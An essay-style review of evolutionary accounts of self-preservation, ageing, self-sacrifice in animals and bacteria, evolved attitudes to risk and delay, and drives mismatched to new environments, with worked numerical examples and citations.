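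Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, objected that self-preservation cannot be the "master motive" of any organism, because selection favors survival only if it leads to reproduction. He also pointed out that human fears are specific, and that people readily come to fear snakes, spiders, heights, darkness and strangers, all of which were probably dangerous to their ancestors. And he asked why knowing about death should produce terror rather than careful planning or a burst of promiscuity.

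In 2006, Lee Kirkpatrick and Carlos Navarrete argued that selection could not have built a general survival instinct, because there is no general way to survive. A response that saves an animal from one danger may be useless or fatal in another, so selection can favour only particular responses to particular problems. An animal usually survives when these mechanisms work, but none of them needs to have survival as its goal. Tooby and Cosmides made the same kind of argument against an all-purpose fitness maximiser.

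Landau and colleagues were replying to an earlier version of the argument that Navarrete and Daniel Fessler published in 2005. They write that humans are "biologically predisposed in many ways toward continued life", a claim compatible with many separate drives. They also think the critics define an instinct too narrowly. If selection could build only fixed responses to narrow problems, they say, there could be no instinct for language or social life either. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because children learning to speak all face much the same task, whereas avoiding starvation and avoiding snakes have little in common except that both keep a person alive.

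Later statements of the theory tend to be more cautious. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* refers to a "proclivity" for self-preservation rather than an instinct, and *The greedy I that gives* describes the theory as treating survival as serving genetic replication.

The two sides may both be largely right. Terror management theory requires that people dread death, but not that they inherit the dread. A child has to learn what death is, and genes may be unable to specify the idea directly. Once people understand death, they can connect it with suffocation, pain and separation from their family, which inherited drives already make them want to avoid. They can also see that death would prevent everything else they hope to do. A general desire to go on living could develop this way within one lifetime, even if selection had built only specific drives, like the fear of hawks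 in a bird that has no such general desire.

The experiments do not settle the matter. Hart (2019), in *What's Death Got to Do With It?*, cites a review of 277 of them that found strong support for the theory, but also studies in which thinking about personal uncertainty had similar effects. Navarrete and colleagues had suggested in 2004 that people who feel threatened side with their own group because they need allies. In 2022 Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments, failed to find the effect, though the theory's supporters disputed the analysis. The argument continued in 2025, when Inzlicht, in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, introduced a colleague's reply a week after declaring the social psychology of death finished. Even a clear result would leave the question about instincts open, since a learned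 dread of death could affect people's attitudes just as an inherited one would.

### Is self-preservation the most basic drive?

Arthur Schopenhauer made the will to live the centre of *The World as Will and Representation*, which he completed in 1818. He believed that the inner nature of everything is a blind striving, which appears in living things as a will to live. He thought people want to live first and only afterwards find reasons to call life good. He regarded the sexual impulse as the strongest expression of this will, so he meant a drive to reproduce as well as to survive.

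Much of Schopenhauer's view fits an evolutionary account. A hare needs no reasons to fear a fox, and its drives lead to reproduction as well as survival. But for Schopenhauer, the will comes first and living bodies express it. Darwin's theory starts with only births, deaths and inherited differences, and animals that struggle to stay alive are one of the results.

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that a living thing wants above all to release its strength, which he called the will to power, and that self-preservation is only a frequent side effect. A year later he added that organisms often risk their survival to grow or gain power, and that wanting merely to preserve oneself is a sign of distress.

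Dunkle (2018), in *Moral physiology and vivisection of the soul*, argues that Nietzsche's target in these passages, which many readers take as an attack on Darwin, was the older and much more widespread view that organisms and their parts work to maintain the whole. Thinkers who shared this view disagreed about the explanation. Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, for example, attributed this self-maintenance to a special formative drive in living matter, while Claude Bernard expected physics and chemistry to account for it. Nietzsche had been reading the zoologist William Rolph, who argued in 1884 that organisms struggle to acquire more than they have, not just to get what they need. Dunkle notes that the point would fail as a criticism of Darwin's theory anyway, because fitness is closer to leaving fertile offspring than to surviving.

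Nietzsche's negative claim holds up well, since animals often risk their lives for other things, but his alternative does not. Some bacteria respond to starvation by turning into spores, which can lie dormant for years while using hardly any energy. This is an effective way to leave descendants where food comes and goes, but it is hard to describe as releasing strength.

Heylighen goes back to something closer to the older view. He traces all value to what biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts, and to do this it has to take in food and get rid of waste. If the process stops, the cell dies. A river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself, but a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. For an organism, then, some things help the process to continue and others threaten it, and he takes this to be the origin of good and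 bad. Even the membrane of the first cells, which let some molecules in and kept others out, was a primitive system of values in his sense. (He also infers that current AI systems, which do not maintain themselves, have no such drive.)

This is a plausible account of how living things came to have needs. An organism has to keep itself going for a while before it can reproduce, and mules still feel hunger and fear even though they are usually sterile. But Heylighen includes growth and reproduction in self-production, and these can conflict with an organism's own survival. A Pacific salmon breaks down its own muscles on the way to its breeding ground and dies soon after breeding. Self-maintenance isn't the root of this behaviour if it means keeping the fish alive, and it is hard to distinguish from fitness if it means continuing the salmon's lineage. It seems better understood as something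 selection has favoured because organisms usually need it to reproduce.

### Why do animals age?

Living longer does not make a species more successful. Colin McGinn points out in his essay *Survival of the Fittest* that turtles are no better adapted than ants just because individual turtles live a long time. Within a species, too, selection can favour a shorter life. Buss notes that men die about seven years earlier than women on average, and links this to a history in which men who took risks gained status and mates. Smoking, working conditions and medical care also affect the gap, so it is a poor measure of selection's effect. Ageing is a clearer case, because we can calculate how much reproduction an early death would prevent.

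Suppose an animal survives each year with probability 0.5, breeds equally well at ages one, two and three, and then stops. Its chances of reaching those ages are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to 0.875. A mutation that kills it just after its first breeding prevents the other two, so the loss is (0.25 + 0.125)/0.875, or 43% of its expected reproduction. If the mutation kills it after the second breeding, the loss is 0.125/0.875, or 14%, and if it kills it after the third, the loss is zero.

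Reproductive value is the expected future reproduction of an individual of a given age, relative to that of a newborn. In a stable population, a newborn can expect to leave one offspring, if we count half of each offspring for each parent. Each of the three breedings must therefore produce 1/0.875, or about 1.14, offspring. An animal about to breed for the first time has a reproductive value of 2, because half of all newborns die in their first year and it has survived. The loss from an early death is the chance of living that long multiplied by the reproductive value that remains.

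| Time of death | Chance of living that long | Remaining reproductive value | Expected reproduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before first breeding | 0.5 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Just after first breeding | 0.5 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Just after second breeding | 0.25 | 0.57 | 14% |
| Just after third breeding | 0.125 | 0 | 0% |

Peter Medawar argued in 1952 that this decline explains ageing. Selection quickly removes mutations that kill young animals, but mutations that do harm only late in life can accumulate. He realised that this would happen even in a species that did not age at first, because accidents and predators would still leave few old individuals. If the animal in the example could breed every year indefinitely, a mutation that killed it just after its tenth breeding would reduce its expected reproduction by only about 0.1%.

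George Williams added in 1957 that selection may actively favour a gene that does damage later if it helps early on. His hypothetical example was a gene that hardens the bones in youth and the arteries in old age. In the three-year animal, suppose a mutation raises the number of young at the first breeding by 30% but kills its bearer after the second. Expected reproduction rises from 0.875 to 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.25, or 0.90, so the mutation spreads even though it removes the animal's chance of a third breeding. Any increase of more than 25% at the first breeding would be enough.

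William Hamilton gave the argument a general mathematical form in 1966. He showed that selection against a cause of death is at full strength until the age of first breeding, then weakens, and disappears once breeding and any other help to relatives have ended. It weakens faster in a growing population, where early offspring count for more. If the population in the example doubled every year, the losses of 43% and 14% would fall to 24% and 5%. Hamilton's conclusion that ageing would evolve in any organism seems too strong, because hydras, small freshwater relatives of jellyfish, show little sign of ageing in the laboratory.

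Evidence from wild animals is mixed on whether animals age more slowly where fewer die from accidents and predators, as the theory is often taken to predict. Steven Austad found in 1993 that opossums on an island with few predators aged more slowly than opossums on the mainland. But in 2004 David Reznick and colleagues found that guppies from streams with many predators did not age faster than other guppies, and in some respects aged more slowly. One reason may be that predators also thin the population and leave more food for the survivors, which changes how selection acts at each age.

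Medawar's and Williams's theories treat ageing as something that selection fails to prevent, or as a side effect of traits that helped earlier in life, and not as an adaptation. Selection within a species would favour individuals that lived and bred for longer, which is the usual objection to the older idea that ageing benefits the species by removing the old and leaving more food for the young.

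Galimov and Gems (2020), in *Death happy*, argue that some animals living in groups of near-identical relatives are exceptions. One is the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose colonies on rotting plants usually begin with three to seven larvae. Most of these worms fertilise themselves with a limited supply of sperm, which they make before their eggs and use up two or three days after reaching maturity. From then on they eat food that younger relatives could use. In a computer model, colonies whose adults died soon after they stopped breeding produced more of the larvae that go on to found new colonies. The advantage was larger when adults ate more.

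A single mutation in the gene *daf-2* can more than double this worm's lifespan. Galimov and Gems think this is surprising if ageing results from many genes with small effects, but it doesn't show that early death is an adaptation. When Nicole Jenkins and colleagues kept long-lived *daf-2* worms together with normal ones in 2004, the normal worms soon took over because they had more young early in life, as Williams's theory predicts. The colony model shows that selection could favour early death under certain conditions, but we would also need to know that wild worms usually live long enough for such a death to matter.

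### When does dying leave more descendants?

In some species, selection favours behaviour that leads directly to an animal's death. The male Australian redback spider somersaults while mating so that his abdomen lies against the female's jaws. Maydianne Andrade reported in 1996 that females ate their mates in about 65% of matings. The eaten males mated for about 25 minutes, compared with 11 for males that survived, and fertilised about twice as many eggs. The females that ate them were also less likely to accept another male.

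A surviving male gives up these advantages for a poor chance of mating again. Andrade later estimated that more than 80% of males die before finding a female. If a survivor fathers one unit of offspring and has a 20% chance of doing so again, it fathers 1.2 units on average, while a male that is eaten fathers about two. For this behavior to evolve, males only have to inherit a tendency to somersault at the right moment, not a desire to die.

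Pacific salmon usually die within weeks of spawning. The standard explanation is that they put all their energy into one attempt because few would live to make another. Suppose a female that saves some energy lays 3,000 eggs and has a 5% chance of returning to lay 3,000 more, for an expected total of 3,150. If spending that energy now would let her lay 3,300, selection favours spending it. Some Atlantic salmon do survive to spawn again.

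Galimov and Gems suggest that the deaths may also have become useful. Carcasses add nutrients to poor streams, young salmon sometimes eat them directly, and starvation can kill up to 90% of the young. Depending on the species, between 73% and 98% of returning adults find the stream where they hatched, so a dead fish may well feed relatives. By Hamilton's rule, even a small benefit to relatives would be enough, because a spawned-out salmon has almost no future reproduction to lose. But the young fish also compete with one another, so food that helps one relative survive may make survival harder for another. The idea is still only a hypothesis, and exhaustion seems enough to explain why the adults die.

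A honeybee worker dies if she stings a mammal, because her barbed sting sticks in its skin and tears out of her body. She can often sting other insects and survive. Workers rarely lay eggs, so a worker who dies defending the nest would have left almost no more offspring anyway, and she protects the queen, who is usually her mother and goes on producing her brothers and sisters. A worker's life is still useful to the colony. Young workers mostly look after the brood inside the nest, and older ones, which have less time left to work, do the more dangerous jobs of guarding and foraging.

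Bacteria can sacrifice themselves on a much larger scale. When *Myxococcus* cells run out of food, up to 100,000 of them gather into a mound. About 80% burst and release nutrients, and the rest become spores. If the cells are genetically identical, their relatedness is 1, so Hamilton's rule requires only that the benefit exceed the cost. A starving cell with a 10% chance of surviving alone should burst if its contents would add more than 0.1 to the expected number of surviving spores.

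A death can help relatives without being a sacrifice by the one that dies. In *Bacillus subtilis*, another bacterium, cells that have started to make spores release toxins that kill neighbours that haven't started, then feed on them. Galimov and Gems distinguish this from self-destruction, even though the dead cell's genes may benefit in both cases. Selection can favour the killing without weakening the victim's defences.

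Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* burst and release a poison that kills unrelated bacteria but usually spares relatives. In *More Bang For Your Buck*, Johnson, Strauss and colleagues (2014) studied a similar strategy in Avida, where short computer programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for space on a grid. The starting program could only copy itself. Mutations could add an instruction that, under the right conditions, gave the program a 5% chance of exploding and destroying itself along with any unrelated programs nearby. After about 3,000 generations, the typical program ran this instruction 2.00 times in its life, compared with 0.04 times for an instruction that did nothing.

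These programs could also evolve the ability to detect how many relatives were close by. Programs with this ability killed an average of 2.0 competitors per explosion, compared with 1.2 for programs that exploded without this information, and they exploded about half as often. They won all 30 contests when the two kinds started in equal numbers, but lost all 30 when they started as 5% of the population. The experiment shows that selection can spread self-destruction among programs that almost certainly feel nothing about dying, but not how often such behaviour would arise in nature, because the researchers supplied the exploding instruction and arranged for it to spare relatives.

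Self-sacrifice can evolve even when the individual that dies loses more than the beneficiary gains. In a mathematical model from *Extraordinary Self-Sacrifice* (Krupp, 2017), this happens if the neighbours of the individual that dies are its relatives and the beneficiary's neighbours are not. The likely reason is that individuals compete for space, so the death makes room for nearby relatives, while the beneficiary takes room from strangers elsewhere.

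### Why do some animals live on after their last birth?

In the three-year example, dying just after the last breeding did not reduce expected reproduction because the young needed no care. Suppose instead that half of each litter dies if the parent does not live for a few weeks after the birth. Dying just after the third breeding then lowers expected reproduction by half of the last litter, or about 7% (0.0625/0.875). Dying just after the second breeding lowers it by 29% instead of 14%, and dying just after the first lowers it by 71% instead of 43%. Selection therefore continues to favor the survival of parents for as long as their young depend on them.

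Help for grown offspring and grandchildren can extend this period much further. Female killer whales usually stop breeding by their forties, but some live for decades longer, and they often lead their relatives to food. In 2012 Emma Foster and colleagues studied long-term records of two populations and found that males over 30 were about 14 times as likely to die in the year after losing a mother who was past breeding. Food shortages might sometimes kill both mother and son, which would exaggerate the effect, but the records suggest that an old female still contributes a good deal to her family's survival.

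Help from older females explains why selection can favour a long life after breeding, but not why females stop breeding so early. A mother has a relatedness of 1/2 to her own young and 1/4 to a grandchild, so if she could raise either equally well, she would pass on more of her genes by having another calf. One explanation is that late births are riskier and that an old mother's calf has to compete for food with her daughters' calves. Another is that selection lengthened life without extending fertility. The same question applies to human grandmothers. The two explanations are compatible, since help from older females could be why selection favoured longer lives.

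## Do attitudes to risk and delay bear the marks of selection?

The economists' models of drives mostly explain things we already knew, such as that people enjoy food. A stricter test is to work out which preferences selection should have favoured, then check whether people have them. Attitudes to risk and delay suit this test because every animal faces an uncertain food supply and the chance of an early death, and economists have spent decades measuring these attitudes in people.

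### Risks that everyone shares

A forager who climbs a tree for honey faces an individual risk, because one person's fall does not make a neighbour's fall more likely. A drought is a shared risk, because it affects everyone at once. Economists call the first kind idiosyncratic risk and the second aggregate risk. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, argued that selection should make people dislike shared risks more than individual ones, even when each person's chances are the same in both.

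Suppose each member of a type has an equal chance of leaving 2 offspring or an average of 0.5. If the outcomes are independent and the population is large, about half its members get the better outcome in each generation. The type therefore grows by a factor of (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25, per generation, and after 20 generations it is about 87 times as numerous.

If everyone shares the same outcome, the whole type either doubles or halves each generation. Over a long period there are about as many good generations as bad ones, and each halving cancels a doubling. The long-run growth factor is the geometric mean, √(2 × 0.5), which is 1, so the type tends neither to grow nor to shrink. After 20 generations, its average size over all possible histories is still 87 times the original, but this average depends on a few extremely lucky histories. The type does as well as the one with individual risk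 only if at least 14 of the 20 generations are good, and the chance of that is under 6%.

The difference arises because two offspring add more to a variant's share of the population when everyone else has few. Someone who faces an individual risk is sometimes lucky in a year that is bad for others, which cannot happen among people who all share a single outcome.

*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) traces the arithmetic to Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen, who published it in 1969. Robson then derived preferences from it. Suppose a person's expected number of offspring is the square root of the units of food they get, and a gamble gives 1 unit or 9 with equal chance. If the risk is individual, the person averages (1 + 3)/2 = 2 offspring, the same as from a certain 4 units. If the risk is shared, the long-run growth factor is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73, the same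 as from a certain 3 units. Selection should therefore produce people who would trade the individual gamble for 4 certain units and the shared one for only 3.

Selection can even favour a gamble that looks worse to the person taking it. Both outcomes of an individual gamble on 1.9 or 0.4 offspring are lower than those of the shared gamble on 2 or 0.5, but a type that takes the individual gamble multiplies by 1.15 each generation instead of 1. Under standard economic theory this choice is a mistake, because the theory assumes that people care only about the probabilities of their own outcomes. Its predictions therefore differ from those of the evolutionary theory.

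A type can also do well if its members don't all behave alike. If half of them take the shared gamble and half settle for one certain offspring, the type grows by a factor of 1.5 in good generations and 0.75 in bad ones. It roughly triples in 20 generations, although neither choice alone would produce long-run growth. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* proposes that selection could favour differences in people's willingness to take shared risks.

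### When the result weakens or reverses

Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes reached a different conclusion in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017). They modelled a population that grows continuously, with birth and death rates that do not depend on age, and found that shared variation in these rates does not affect long-run growth. A population that spends half its time growing at 3% a year and half at 1% ends up the same size as one that always grows at 2%.

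*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) shows that the two results are consistent. Doubling and halving correspond to growth rates of equal size and opposite sign, so they average zero. The shared gamble is therefore as good as a steady growth rate of zero, but worse than a steady 1.25 offspring per generation. The disagreement is about which comparison is right.

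The answer depends on how births translate into growth. If newborns could breed at once, doubling the birth rate would double the growth rate (ignoring deaths). But girls take many years to mature, so each further increase in the birth rate raises growth by less, and a fall in births lowers growth more than an equal rise increases it. Robson and Samuelson consider women who have 0.1 daughters a year from the age of 15, which gives growth of about 4.8% a year before deaths. If the birth rate instead alternates between long periods at 0.05 and long periods at 0.15, growth averages about 4.6%. A steady 0.091 daughters a year would give the same growth, so the shared variation has the same effect as losing about 9% of births. They calculate an aversion to shared variation of 0.66 for this case, on a scale where 0 means indifference and 1 means the full effect in Robson's original model.

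In other versions of the model, shared risk is an advantage. Small, lasting swings in the birth rate speed up growth if they affect only young parents and slow it down if they affect only older ones. Robson and Samuelson infer that people should seek shared risks to their income when young and avoid them later. That would fit older people moving their savings out of the stock market, though ordinary retirement planning would explain that too.

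A type grows faster when luck runs in families. If luck passed perfectly from parent to offspring, half of the original lines would double in every generation and the other half would dwindle. After 20 generations the type would be about 524,000 times as numerous, compared with 87 times when each generation's luck is independent. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) shows that even partly heritable risk produces faster growth than purely individual or shared risk. Selection therefore need not produce the extra dislike of shared risk that the simpler models predict.

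### An experimental test

Robson and Robalino describe a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested the prediction. Each volunteer chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. The volunteer earned a fixed amount per box if the laser passed above the stack and nothing if it hit. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes, and someone who disliked risk would stack fewer.

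Everyone did the task alone and then did one of three social versions.

| Version | What changed | Result compared with the task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | The choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and one laser fired at all of them | Less risk |
| Shared outcome | Volunteers saw the stacks of 30 others and chose only their own, and one laser fired at all of them | Less risk |
| Opposite outcome | As above, but the volunteer's stack hung from the ceiling, so the laser tended to spare it when it hit the others | Slightly more risk, but not a statistically significant difference |

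For any given number of boxes, a volunteer's own chances were the same in every version, so standard theory predicts no difference in their choices. In the leading version, people might have been cautious because they disliked gambling with other people's money. The shared-outcome version rules this out, because each volunteer's choice there affected nobody else. Seeing the other stacks could still have influenced them. Chmura, Nguyen and Biermann (2026), in *Evolutionarily optimal risk aversion*, found that people do revise the risks they accept when they learn what others chose. But volunteers in the opposite-outcome version also saw the other stacks and did not become more cautious, which suggests that the shared outcome mattered.

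The effect seems to be small. Volunteers stacked an average of 19.5 boxes when alone, which Robson and Robalino convert to a score of 0.738, where 1 means indifference to risk. They report that the score fell by a statistically significant 0.0118 in the leading version, and they compare this drop to the difference between men and women. With their utility function, that drop would lower the best stack by only about a fifth of a box.

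The theory also concerns risks shared by most of a population, whereas sharing an outcome with 30 strangers, as in the experiment, would have almost no effect on a variant's growth. Robson and Robalino suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that also operates in small groups. This is possible, but the original theory did not predict it. Since some evolutionary models predict indifference to shared risk or even a liking for it, the experiment is better evidence for one family of models than for the general claim that selection shaped attitudes to risk.

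### How impatient should people be?

A discount rate measures how much less a person values a benefit for each year they have to wait. At 5% a year, £100 next year is worth about £95 now.

Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), derived a discount rate from relatedness and the length of a generation. Suppose a mother of 20 can use some resources now or save them for her daughter to use at 20. In a stable population, both would have the same expected reproduction ahead of them at that age. But the mother's relatedness to her daughter is only one half, so saving is worthwhile only if the resources at least double in value over a generation. If a generation is 30 years, that takes a return of about 2.3% a year.

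Rogers argued that long-run market interest rates, after inflation, should settle near this level, at about 2% a year. At 3%, £100 grows to about £243 in 30 years, so people could raise their fitness by saving more, which would push rates down. At 1%, it grows to only £135, so they would do better to spend. He also concluded that young adults should discount the future faster than older adults.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers's paper, accept his basic method but argue that the 2% figure does not follow. His calculation works only if the mother's best plan is to keep some resources and give some to her daughter at the same age. If her best plan is to give nothing at that age, the two uses need not be equally valuable, and we can't calculate an exact discount rate from them. In a blog post on the dispute, *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, Collins adds that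 a mother could also save for her daughter's thirtieth birthday or any other, and that the answer depends on the chance of dying at each age.

In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2008) look instead at when people reproduce within one life. Someone who delays having a child by a year may die first, and in a growing population a child born later is also a smaller share of the total. If all risks are individual, the discount rate should equal the death rate plus the population's growth rate. The human population grew extremely slowly over most of our history, so growth adds almost nothing to the discount rate. Robson and Robalino put the ordinary death rate of adult foragers at about 2% a year, which would again give a discount rate of about 2%.

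Shared disasters could increase impatience. *Impatience and aggregate risk*, by Collins, gives an extreme example in which a population is equally likely to double or die out each year, so its expected size stays constant. Anyone alive later must descend from people whose population doubled every year. For those people, delaying a birth by a year halved its contribution to the later population, so selection would favour great impatience even though expected growth was zero.

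Robson and Robalino describe a milder case with birth rates based on the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay. If nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5% a year. Ordinary deaths lower this by 2 percentage points, so something else must lower it by another 3.5 to keep long-run growth at zero. A disaster with a 1% chance each year would do this if it killed 97% of the population. It would add only about 1% to each person's yearly risk of death, but because the deaths would happen together, it would reduce long-run growth by 3.5 percentage points. Deaths that are equally likely at all ages don't change the advantage of having a child sooner, so the discount rate would be the full 5.5%.

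| Basis for the rate | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Rogers's relatedness argument | About 2% |
| Ordinary death rate of adult foragers | About 2% |
| The same with shared disasters | About 5.5% |
| Most estimates from outside the laboratory, according to Robson and Robalino | Up to about 5% |
| Typical measured rates, according to Collins | Above 10% |

The agreement between 5.5% and the estimates from outside the laboratory is less impressive than it looks, because Robson and Robalino chose the size of the disasters to bring growth down to zero. It is hard to believe that disasters killed 97% of people about once a century. Disasters that killed half the population about every 20 years would also hold growth at zero, but they seem scarcely more likely. Robson and Robalino cite a 2023 genetic study that inferred that our ancestors' numbers fell from about 100,000 to 1,000 somewhat less than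 a million years ago. Other geneticists dispute that study, and one such event would not show that disasters were frequent. Even without disasters, food shortages could have kept the population stable by lowering births whenever it became crowded.

Robson and Robalino doubt that the high discount rates found in experiments describe behaviour outside the laboratory, and suggest that subjects may seem more impatient than they are because they find the questions difficult. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because we first have to decide which measurements count.

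The models also differ on how impatience changes with age. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, expect the young to be more impatient than the old, as Rogers does. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that impatience is probably U-shaped, high in youth and old age and lower in between. Surveys could distinguish these patterns, but finding either one would lend little support to a theory that allows both.

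A more basic objection is that foragers could rarely store food or lend it at interest, so they might have had no choices that depended on a discount rate. Robson and Robalino reply that adult foragers feed children for many years before the children can feed themselves, which works like a large loan between generations. On a smaller scale, people could also work now for a later benefit, for instance by making a good bow.

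### Why should satisfaction adjust?

Money and comfort often make people happier for a while, but then their satisfaction drifts back towards its old level. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill. Several economists have argued that it results from the brain's limited precision.

Suppose a forager's daily haul is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 kilograms, and the forager's brain can only sort options into "good" and "poor". When two options fall on the same side of the dividing line, the forager has to guess, and guesses wrong half the time. With the line at 5 kilograms, the forager chooses wrongly 25% of the time, compared with 41% for a line at 9. Nine evenly spaced lines would reduce the error to 5%.

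If the forager moves to richer country where hauls range from 10 to 20 kilograms, all the old lines are too low. Every option looks excellent, and the forager can only guess between them. To choose well, the brain has to move its lines up into the new range, which puts an average day in the middle of the scale again. If satisfaction follows the scale, the forager is no happier than before, despite having three times as much food. In a simulation that Robson and Robalino describe, average utility rises sharply when conditions improve and then returns to its original level.

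The argument depends on two limits. Neurons can fire only so fast, which restricts how strong a feeling can be, and their firing is noisy, so people confuse options that feel nearly the same. Without either one of these limits, people could tell any two options apart, because the brain could either use an enormous scale of feeling or detect tiny differences on a small one. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker developed this idea in 2007, and Robson and Samuelson (2011) used it in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* to explain why people often fail to foresee the adjustment.

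In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman reported that students in Michigan and southern California were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected Californians to be happier. Schkade and Kahneman treated that expectation as an error that could lead people to move for bad reasons. Robson and Samuelson argue that a similar error could have been useful. A forager who knew that satisfaction would settle at the same level everywhere would have little reason to move to a richer area, even though more of their children would survive there. The forager does best if they expect lasting pleasure from the move but get used to the new place once they arrive.

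Some of the evidence comes from the brain. In 2014 William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz had two monkeys choose between gambles and certain amounts of juice, and inferred from their choices how much utility each got from different amounts. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning, responded to unexpected juice in close proportion to this utility. Robson and Samuelson also cite experiments in which neurons encoded how good a reward was relative to the alternatives, and others in which the response to electrical stimulation of reward areas stopped growing once the stimulation was strong enough. These findings support the model's assumptions about the brain, but they do not show that selection favoured adjustment because it prevented mistakes, since neurons might adjust simply to save energy.

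The model also implies that people should like rising incomes, because their dividing lines lag behind and each year's pay then seems good. Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens found in 1993 that the wages of airline pilots and intercity bus drivers rise with years of service by more than training or growing skill seems to justify. But employers might offer rising pay to keep experienced staff. People also don't always adjust as completely as the model predicts. Richard Lucas found in 2007, for instance, that the satisfaction of people who became severely disabled stayed well below its earlier level for years.

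### Explanations or untested stories?

Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), objects that Robson does not try to show that our ancestors faced the problems in his models. In one model, individuals choose repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds, and better gambles occasionally appear. Vromen suspects that Robson chose this problem because it is easy to solve mathematically, and finds it hard to believe that it shaped anyone's emotions tens of thousands of years ago.

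Vromen defends Robson against the charge of circular reasoning. He argues that using economic theory to study the evolution of economic behaviour is legitimate, because the analysis could have shown that some other way of making decisions left more descendants. He also allows that all of Robson's conclusions may be correct, but objects that the arguments do not establish them.

This criticism applies much more strongly to some models than to others. The 5.5% discount rate depends on a particular history of disasters for which there is little evidence. The result about shared risk depends less on historical details, because droughts and epidemics must have affected whole populations at once, though the age-based models show that some details still matter.

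The philosopher Armin Schulz doubts that utility and fitness match closely enough for such arguments to work. In the square-root example, the individual gamble on 1 or 9 units of food was worth a certain 4 units in terms of offspring. But suppose a person's satisfaction rises steadily until they are full at 4 units, then stops rising. The gamble gives them an average satisfaction of (1 + 4)/2, so they would exchange it for a certain 2.5 units. Their attitude to risk reflects how much food it takes to fill them as well as how food affects reproduction. Money in a laboratory is even less closely tied to reproduction, since a few pounds make no difference to how many children a volunteer will have.

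Oprea and Robalino's design avoids part of this problem, because it compares the same person's choices with and without a shared outcome. Whatever the relationship between money and satisfaction, it is the same in both tasks, so it can't explain a difference in choices between them. The comparison can't show whether selection would have favoured people's overall level of caution.

A successful prediction is the best reply to the charge of storytelling, and the clearest one here is the extra dislike of shared risk. Robson published it 28 years before the experiment, and standard theory gave no reason to expect it. The other successes are explanations of facts that were already known. Robson and Orr (2021) use the same result to explain why people invest less in the stock market than their caution elsewhere would suggest, but economists had been trying to explain that since the 1980s. Psychologists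 had described the hedonic treadmill, and economists had measured discount rates, long before anyone derived them from these models.

Another prediction has not yet been tested. If long-run population growth was close to zero everywhere, people whose ancestors had low death rates should be more patient today, to the extent that genes affect patience. A survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries found Swedes among the most patient and Egyptians among the less patient. Robson and Robalino propose comparing such results with death rates over the last few thousand years, but nobody yet has detailed enough estimates of those rates. Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because countries also differ in wealth, schooling and how safe people's savings are.

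## What happens to evolved drives in a new environment?

Selection fits drives and preferences to conditions that last for many generations, but conditions can change much faster. A drive responds to a cue, such as a smell or a shape, that was associated with survival or reproduction in the ancestral environment, the conditions in which selection shaped the drive. If the cue stops predicting survival or reproduction, the animal usually keeps following it.

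Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, give the example of sea turtles. Hatchlings emerge on beaches at night and crawl towards light. The light of the open horizon used to lead them to the sea, but the lights of beachfront buildings now lead some of them inland, where they are unlikely to survive.

### When is a cue worth following?

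Suppose a pair of migrating birds has to choose between nesting in a wood that is already green and one that is still bare. A pair raises three young to adulthood in the wood that will have more caterpillars later in the spring, and one in the other wood. In the ancestral environment, the green wood had more caterpillars 90% of the time, so pairs that chose it raised 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8 young on average. Pairs that chose at random raised two.

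People then plant a foreign tree that comes into leaf early but supports few insects. The green wood is now the better one only 20% of the time.

| Average young raised | Green is better 90% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the green wood | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Choose at random | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Choose the bare wood | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Once the cue is right less than half the time, following it is worse than ignoring it. Between 90% and 50%, the preference for green is less useful than it was but still worth having. Below 50% it is a mismatch, a trait that raised fitness in the ancestral environment but lowers it in the present one. At 20%, a bird could still use the colour of the wood to find caterpillars by avoiding green, but a bird that simply likes green will usually choose the wrong wood.

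The break-even point depends on what is at stake. If acting on a cue gains *B* when the cue is right and costs *C* when it is wrong, following it pays when

*q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*),

where *q* is the share of cases in which the cue is right. In the woodland example *B* and *C* are both one offspring, so the threshold is one half. For an animal that hears a rustle, a needless dash might cost 0.1% of its expected reproduction and a necessary one might save 10%. The threshold is then about 1%. A fall from 90% to 20% would ruin the preference for green woods but leave the fear of rustling well worth having.

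### Bottles, giant eggs and asphalt

In the early 1980s the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. Female jewel beetles are large and golden brown, with dimpled wing cases. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the males were responding to the bottles' colour and to light reflected by small bumps on the glass.

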